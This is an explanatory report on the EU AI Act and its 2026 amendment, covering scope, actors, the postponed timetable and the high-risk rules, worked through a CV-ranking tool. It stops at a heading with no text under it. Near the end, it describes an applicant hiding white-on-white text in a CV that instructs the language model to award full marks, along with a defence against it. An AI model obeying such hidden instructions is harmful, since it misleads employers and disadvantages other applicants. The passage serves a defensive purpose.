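# What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable AI models

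## What the AI Act regulates and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets common rules for selling and using artificial intelligence in the EU. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without needing national legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote on laws, signed it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In July 2026 they amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplified parts of the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

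The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives two reasons for its rules in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that are not binding themselves but help courts interpret the articles. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep member states from splitting the single market with different national rules. Member states therefore may not add their own restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows them.

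### Product-safety law, extended to fundamental rights

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems by the same method the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices, now called the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write the essential requirements into law. The manufacturer checks the product against them before the first sale and affixes the CE marking to declare that it complies. National authorities police the market afterwards.

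Article 16 lists what the maker of such a system must do. It must build the system to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and it must run a documented quality management system. Before selling the system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements, and then sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and, for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, register the system in an EU database. It must keep the paperwork available to the authorities for ten years. If it has reason to think the system does not comply, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

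Most of the duties apply before sale, and most fall on the maker. The maker also generally carries out the assessment itself. Recital 125 explains that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but that AI brought risks of a different nature. The Act therefore limits outside assessment, at least in an initial phase, to AI in regulated products and to biometric systems.

The method works less well for fundamental rights than for lifts. A manufacturer can test in the factory whether a lift holds its rated load, but whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends partly on who uses it, on which applicants, and on what the user does with the scores. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, acknowledges that certain risks to fundamental rights can be fully identified only once the context of use is known. The Act therefore also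 places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. Among these organisations, public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Other laws still apply, so a person harmed by an AI system keeps any rights they already have under data protection, labour, consumer and product liability law.

### Two tracks: AI systems and general-purpose models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, the software that people use, and another for general-purpose AI models, which serve as components of such systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, recommendation or decision. The definition covers systems that learn from data or reason from knowledge encoded by experts, but excludes programs that only execute rules written by people.

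The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the Act bans the top level. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

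The second level is high-risk systems, which the Act permits subject to the product-safety procedure. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. At the third level, the Act requires only transparency. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. A system can fall under both levels, and Article 50(6) keeps the high-risk duties in force when a transparency duty also applies.

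The Commission calls all other AI systems unregulated and estimates that they make up 85% of the total. That estimate dates from the preparation of the original proposal, published in April 2021, so it is a poor guide to the market in 2026. "Unregulated" is slightly too strong, because Article 4 requires every provider and deployer of AI systems, whatever the risk level, to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, however, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

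The second track covers general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. Large models that generate text or images are typical examples. A model alone is not an AI system, because it still lacks parts such as a user interface. All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also write technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, but developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from these two duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 also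 requires providers of these models to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The Act classifies an AI system mainly by its intended purpose, as the provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That criterion is hard to apply to a model that can serve thousands of purposes, so the Act classifies models by their capability and reach instead.

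The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for AI models. Those rules took shape after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online.

OpenAI is also subject to the rules for both models and systems, because it develops the GPT models and offers ChatGPT, an AI system that runs on them. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available in the EU has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. As a model provider, OpenAI must therefore provide documentation, have a copyright policy and test its most capable models for safety. As the provider of ChatGPT, it must tell users that they are talking to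 an AI. If it also sold a tool for ranking job applicants, it would have to follow the full high-risk procedure for that tool. If a recruitment firm built such a tool on an OpenAI model, the firm would have the high-risk duties and OpenAI would keep the duties for the model.

The Commission supervises models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most systems. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that run on a model from the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise certain of these systems, such as those subject to specific sectoral supervision.

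### Providers, deployers, importers

A company's duties depend on its role, as defined in Article 3. The definitions here follow the amended wording consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, even if free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer.

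"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The provider must finish its assessment by then. The Act treats a company's first use of a system it built for itself as "putting into service", which carries the same duties.

An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market an AI system bearing the name of someone established outside the EU. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment, drawn up the documentation, affixed the CE marking and appointed a representative in the EU. Distributors, who come later in the supply chain, make a shorter check of the marking and accompanying documents. The legal definitions of importer and distributor cover only AI systems, so a general-purpose model has neither in the legal sense.

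Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all the provider duties in Article 16. The chatbot's maker would then have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

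### Reach beyond the EU, and what falls outside

Article 2 of the AI Act binds anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are located. Before placing a high-risk system or a general-purpose model on that market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, whom the authorities can contact instead of the provider. Among providers of general-purpose models, only those offering open models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement.

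The Act also covers providers and deployers of AI systems abroad whenever someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, it applies if a Spanish bank sends loan applications to a contractor in India that scores them there with an AI system and returns only the scores, even though nobody has sold or run the system in the EU. The legislators wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving the computation elsewhere. It is not certain how far this rule reaches, because Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while recital 22 refers to output that "is intended to be used" there. If a foreign company's customer passes results on to the EU without the company's knowledge, the company would be covered under the first wording but perhaps not under the second. The article is the binding text, but a court may well interpret it in light of the recital.

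The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. A provider that markets one system to both armies and police forces must therefore comply, though the army's own use remains outside the Act. If an agency uses a military system for policing, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act and the agency must make sure it complies. The exclusion mentions systems but not models, so a developer keeps its duties for a general-purpose model even if it also supplies the model to a defence ministry.

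The Act excludes systems and models created and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions, which have separate rules. A company can thus train and study a commercial model for months before most of the duties begin. The Act is less clear about models that a company keeps for internal use. Recital 97 exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The articles do not specify how this fits with duties that otherwise begin when a model is placed on the market.

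The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to a transparency duty. For products such as cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery, it leaves nearly all the substantive requirements to the laws on those products.

### Standards, guidelines and codes of practice

The articles state the results required but seldom how to achieve them. Article 15, for example, calls for cybersecurity "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which is too general for an engineer to build from. Three kinds of document, with different legal force, fill in the detail.

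European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. An authority that doubts the system then has to show what is wrong with it. Standards are voluntary, but the maker of a biometric system may assess it alone if it has applied them in full, and otherwise usually needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to do the assessment. The two organisations in charge, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline of August 2025, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption. A provider that departs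 from those has to justify its solution as at least equivalent.

Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, for instance on the definition of an AI system or the scope of the prohibitions, but they are not binding. A national court may interpret the Act differently, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority on its meaning. In practice, guidelines matter most for the rules on general-purpose AI models, which the Commission also enforces.

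Codes of practice are voluntary, and the main one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Under Article 53(4), a model provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Following a code is weaker than following a standard, because Article 53(4) attaches a presumption of conformity only to standards. Under recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The 2024 text let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The amendment removed that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Signing a code therefore gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but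 the AI Office can still find that it has broken the law.

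## How the obligations were staged from 2024 and what was postponed in 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies had no duties under it for another six months. Article 113 set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions for parts that would apply earlier or later. The 2026 amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems and left most other dates unchanged.

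### The original timetable

Under the 2024 wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, the definitions, the AI literacy duty and the prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. According to Recital 179, the prohibitions started early because the banned practices carry an unacceptable risk, and because the bans could then influence other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, before any authority was ready to enforce them.

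The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, together with those on national authorities, notified bodies and penalties. According to the same recital, the authorities and notified bodies had to be working before the high-risk rules were due to apply a year later, and the rules for models could not wait because models were developing and spreading so fast. But Article 113 delayed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that the Commission would therefore be unable to penalise these providers until 2 August 2026.

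Nearly everything else was due to apply from that general date, above all the transparency duties and the high-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow on 2 August 2027. Recital 179 does not explain the extra year. The likely reason is that these products already have their own certification procedures, and manufacturers and notified bodies had to fit the new requirements into them.

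The table sets the original dates beside the current ones.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models; national authorities; most penalties | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties; fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
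| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) set up by each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
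| Systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of the product (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | unchanged |
| Older AI components of the EU's own large IT systems for borders, visas and asylum | 31 December 2030 | unchanged |

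The binding text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the 2 August 2030 deadline for public authorities that was already in the 2024 text. It ties the cut-off for calling a high-risk system "older" to the new start of the high-risk rules. Some published timetables contain errors on these points. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the 2030 deadline as new. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the deadline as 31 December 2030 and still uses August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems.

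### How the amendment was made

The Commission's version of the amendment, proposed on 19 November 2025, set no fixed starting date for the high-risk rules. They would begin after a transition period, once the Commission had confirmed that enough standards and other support were available. Without that confirmation, they would still begin at most 16 months late for sensitive uses and 12 months late for products.

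Some member states wanted fixed dates instead. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of their views from February, Denmark supported "definitive deadlines" and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Parliament and the Council then set the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

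The negotiators were short of time because the original high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment was in force by then. Finland warned in the same comments that adding new prohibitions would slow the process down. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, according to the certification company DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026). A round of talks failed in late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The two sides reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

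The new prohibitions were kept despite Finland's objection. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. The member states' comments show that Spain had already proposed such a ban within the Council in February, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits the idea to Parliament during the final negotiations.

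The ban's starting date was a compromise. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported in April that Parliament's lead negotiator, Michael McNamara, thought the ban could apply as early as July, while the Council wanted roughly February 2027. It also reported that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, criticized the drafts for giving little clarity on which safeguards would be enough. Recital 12 of the final text partly addresses this criticism. It counts measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include data cleaning, refusal training and output filters.

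### The reasons for the delay and the objections to it

According to Recital 2 of the amendment, the delay was due to late standards and to national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements being set up slowly, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Recital 40, keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

The record supports the recitals' factual claims. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, only a few had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, among them Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, according to the think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and published only a draft on 19 May. Companies therefore got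 more time mainly because public bodies and standards organisations had missed their deadlines.

Reuters reported that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech. The lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. According to Soares, their report concluded that the Commission's simplification proposals came from corporate wish lists. Supporters replied that companies needed time. *Agreement reached* (2026), a statement by Parliament's centre-right EPP Group, presented the deal as making the rules "more workable in practice".

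The meeting figures are evidence of unequal access, but not that lobbying caused the postponement, since the standards would have been late anyway. It is more plausible that lobbying influenced parts of the proposal that had little to do with standards. For example, the Commission wanted to drop the duty to register systems in sensitive areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council rejected that change, as Cooley notes, and only reduced the information that providers must enter.

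The data protection authorities accepted the grounds for a delay but not all of its terms. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to minimise delays because AI was changing so fast, and to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as transparency. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also questioned whether a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty, and noted that in 2021 they had opposed exempting systems already on the market.

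The legislators addressed some of these points. They replaced the movable deadline with fixed dates and kept August 2026 as the date for the transparency duties of Article 50. They gave providers of older generative systems four months to add machine-readable marking, instead of the six that the Commission had proposed. However, they postponed the transparency requirements in the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, along with the rest of those rules. They also kept the exemption for existing systems and set a later cut-off date for it.

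Industry objected to the original date. Cooley reports that companies and member states feared having to demonstrate conformity before the technical standards existed. Without the standards, a company would have had to show by its own methods that it met very general requirements. The postponement solves this problem only if the standards arrive in time, and DQS wrote in March 2026 that they would come at the end of the year at the earliest. By choosing fixed dates, the legislators gave up a safeguard in the Commission's proposal, which would have postponed the rules if the standards were delayed further, but only up to those same dates.

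The law does not guarantee timely guidance either. Recital 40 says only that the Commission should have its support measures ready "in due time". Denmark had asked for guidance to be issued at least six months before the high-risk rules start, but the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for sensitive uses begin.

### High-risk systems already on the market

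Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly from that date onwards. According to Recital 39 of the amendment, the date the first unit was placed on the market counts for all units of the same "type and model".

Suppose that in November 2027 a software company sells one licence for a tool that ranks job applicants. The rules for recruitment tools begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and the company sells 500 more licences of the same version in 2028 and 2029. All of them are exempt because the company lawfully sold the first one before the cut-off. It needs no conformity assessment, technical documentation or CE marking for any of them. Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that buys its licence in 2029 is also exempt from the Act's duties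 for users of high-risk systems.

A competitor that first sells a similar tool in January 2028 must go through the full procedure. EU product law usually requires each individual item, such as a toy or a lift, to meet the rules in force when that item reaches the market, but Recital 39 is more lenient.

A significant change ends the exemption. If the first company rebuilds its tool in 2030 around a new ranking model, it must complete the conformity assessment before it sells the new version. Minor corrections probably would not end the exemption, but it is hard to tell which changes are significant. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never had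 an initial assessment, so its provider cannot use one to show that it had planned the change.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this arrangement gives companies an incentive to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected that many high-risk systems would never have to comply.

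The critics are right about the law. A single sale before the cut-off is enough to qualify for the exemption, the exemption has no end date for private users, and the postponement gave companies 16 more months to make that sale. The incentive predates the amendment, since the 2024 text had the same exemption with a cut-off in August 2026. None of the three critics named a company that was bringing a launch forward, so they were predicting a rush in April 2026, not reporting one.

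Launching early gains little for a company that replaces its underlying model every year, because the next redesign would probably end the exemption. The gain is much larger for software that customers use unchanged for a decade, such as some scoring systems. But the exemption also discourages providers from improving these systems, since a major change, even one that makes a system fairer or safer, brings in all the duties the provider had avoided. The Act's prohibitions still apply to exempt systems, as do other laws on data protection and discrimination. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not been changed.

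### Models from before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. A developer that released a model in July 2025 thus has two years to write the documentation and adopt a copyright policy, while one that released a model in September 2025 had to comply from the start.

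Stieffatre reported that the two years were meant to give providers time to adapt their models. The 2026 amendment did not change this deadline. Unlike the rule for high-risk systems, the duty applies even if the provider never alters the model, so rushing out a model in mid-2025 could only delay the duty.

### The status of Articles 72, 73 and 86

The amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers. Three important duties for high-risk systems are in Chapter IX. No exception mentions them, so they formally began to apply on the general date, 2 August 2026. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases certain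 decisions about them on a high-risk system.

Parliament and the Council could have avoided this by keeping the older wording. For AI in products, the 2024 version of Article 113 postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared in the Act. The new version instead lists the sections it postpones, and leaves out even Section 5 of Chapter III, on conformity assessment and registration. Formally, a provider would therefore have to assess its system against requirements that do not yet apply.

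The three articles have almost no practical effect yet because they concern high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for products. Other parts of the amendment suggest that the legislators expected the monitoring and reporting duties to start at the same time as the other high-risk rules. The Commission's guidance on monitoring under Article 72 is not due until September 2027. Recital 42, on machinery, lists Articles 72 and 73 among the rules that the separate machinery law must reflect by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules.

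The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) supports the same reading. Any system on sale in 2026 was on the market before the high-risk rules start, so its provider can argue that the Act, including Article 73, does not yet apply to it. Taken literally, though, that argument would also exempt such systems from the transparency duties, whose August 2026 start date the legislators deliberately kept.

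The Commission's published dates do not settle the question. In September 2025, before it proposed the amendment, the Commission announced that incident reporting would apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Its current timetable gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the "obligations regarding high-risk systems" for sensitive uses, but does not mention the three articles. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, is more explicit. It dates the duty to report serious incidents to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

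Law firms have mostly addressed the issue indirectly. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) warns that the delay does not cover every provision relevant to high-risk systems, but gives transparency as its example. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) likewise stresses that the amendment postpones only certain obligations and categories of system. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists the rules enforceable from that date as the prohibitions, the duties for models, the transparency rules and AI literacy, and does not include incident reporting.

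Providers therefore probably do not have to report incidents under Article 73 before December 2027, although only the Court of Justice could settle the point. Article 86 is somewhat more likely to apply before then, because it refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and the amendment did not postpone that annex. A job applicant rejected in early 2027 by an employer that used a ranking tool could argue that the list alone makes the tool high-risk. The employer would reply that a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which exempts some of the listed systems and does not yet apply.

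## High-risk by use: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The company plans to sell it to employers across the EU from 2028, when the high-risk rules for sensitive uses will already apply. Before the first sale, the company has to work out whether the tool is high-risk, build and test it to meet Articles 9 to 15, and carry out a conformity assessment.

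### Classification under Annex III

Annex III groups high-risk uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if it matches a specific use listed for one of these areas, not merely because it operates in that area. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already on it.

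For employment, the list covers systems used to recruit or select people, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor performance. The company's tool filters applications and evaluates candidates, so it is on the list.

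The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the guidelines list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as an example of high-risk systems, and include freelancers and platform workers, as well as employees, among the workers covered.

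Leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not exempt the tool from the high-risk category. In the European Commission's view, only the intended purpose counts, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it cannot exempt them. A disclaimer does not exempt the tool either if the marketing contradicts it. Under the draft, a general assistant also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. To avoid the classification under this broad reading, a company that sells a general chatbot would have to exclude hiring in its terms of service and keep it out of its examples and sales material.

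### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
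- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The exceptions exist because such systems do not usually materially influence the decision. Some recruitment software would qualify. A program that converts CVs into a uniform format or finds duplicates performs a narrow procedural task. One that improves the wording of an assessment a recruiter has already written meets the second condition, and one that indexes applications so that recruiters can search them does preparatory work.

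The ranking tool meets none of the conditions. The European Commission argues that a system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and that a specific evaluation of a case is more than preparation. The recruiter has not yet assessed anyone when the tool produces its list, so there is no completed human work for it to improve or compare. Splitting the tool into separate modules for reading, comparing and sorting would not change this, because under the draft, modules that together influence a decision count as one system.

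Even a system that meets one of the conditions remains high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The ranking tool profiles applicants because it uses their career histories to estimate how well they would do a job.

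The four conditions are open to interpretation, so without the rule on profiling, the company could argue that its scores were only suggestions and had no material influence on recruiters. The rule also covers some systems that look harmless, such as a tool in one of the draft's examples that checks whether recruiters depart from their earlier decision patterns. That tool could fit the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the result to predict or judge anything about them. A program that only checks whether applicants for a driving job have uploaded a licence is probably not profiling either.

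A provider that claims an exception must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in the EU database. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the system is on the Annex III list, identify the condition that applies and show that the system does not profile people. No authority approves the claim in advance, but a market surveillance authority can ask for the document at any time and reassess the system under Article 80. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it can impose a fine.

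### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in businesses. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

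The sample was not representative of the market, and the study predates the final wording of Annex III and the exceptions, so its percentages are weak evidence about 2026. The size of the unclear group is more informative because it shows why companies wanted the Commission's overdue guidelines.

Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that officials needed more time to work through feedback. The Commission later extended its consultation on the draft guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, though they are non-binding. The delay makes little difference for the ranking tool, because Annex III and the profiling rule already classify it as high-risk.

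### What Articles 9 to 15 require of the tool

Article 8 requires a high-risk system to comply with Articles 9 to 15, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. The wording below comes from Osborne Clarke's consolidated version of the amended text.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the tool. The company has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and adopt measures against them. It must then update the analysis with data from actual use. A ranking tool might undervalue foreign degrees, or mark down people with career gaps, which would disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone who scores under 50.

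The company should first remove or reduce risks through the tool's design where technically feasible, for example by stopping it from using career gaps. It should then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably address through design or information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify what level is acceptable or who judges it, so in practice the company decides first.

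Article 10 governs the data used to train, validate and test the tool. Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must know where the CVs came from and why they were originally collected. It must also state what it assumes the data measure. A company that trains the tool on past hiring decisions, for example, assumes that employers hired the best candidates, and the tool may learn those employers' preferences along with their good judgement. The data must also suit the place where the tool is used, so a company that trained it on Dutch CVs would need to check that they were adequate for use in Portugal.

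Many companies would now build a tool that ranks job applicants on a general-purpose model that someone else trained. Article 10 does not explain how a company should vouch for training data it has never seen. The company can control the data it adds and the data it tests on, but for the rest it depends on what the model's developer discloses.

Under Article 11, the company must write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Small and medium-sized enterprises can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

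Article 12 requires the tool to automatically record the events needed to spot risks and monitor the tool in use. The Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification systems, so the company has to decide what this tool logs. A useful log would contain the software version, each application's score and any case where the recruiter departed from the ranking. The company must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is short for a hiring dispute, since a rejected applicant may take months to suspect discrimination.

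Article 13 requires the tool to come with instructions for the employer. These must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances in which it performs worse, and how to interpret a score. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups of people, so an employer could learn, for example, that it is less reliable for applicants over 55. Article 13 does not give applicants a right to this information.

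Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the tool effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the tool. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This matters for a ranked list because a recruiter with 300 applications may never open the last 250. The company could respond by showing reasons for each score and mixing some lower-ranked applications in with the higher-ranked ones. Article 14 does not require these particular features, and it does not require anyone to read every CV.

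Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The company can measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, or how its scores relate to later performance among the people hired, but both measures are incomplete. Robustness is easier to check, since two versions of the same CV with different layouts should receive nearly the same score. If the tool continues to learn after sale, the company must also address feedback loops, in which the tool's rankings influence the hiring data it later learns from.

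The cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make the model fail. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page to instruct the language model to give the CV full marks. The company needs a defence against this, such as removing text that a human reader could not see.

### Testing and the missing pass mark

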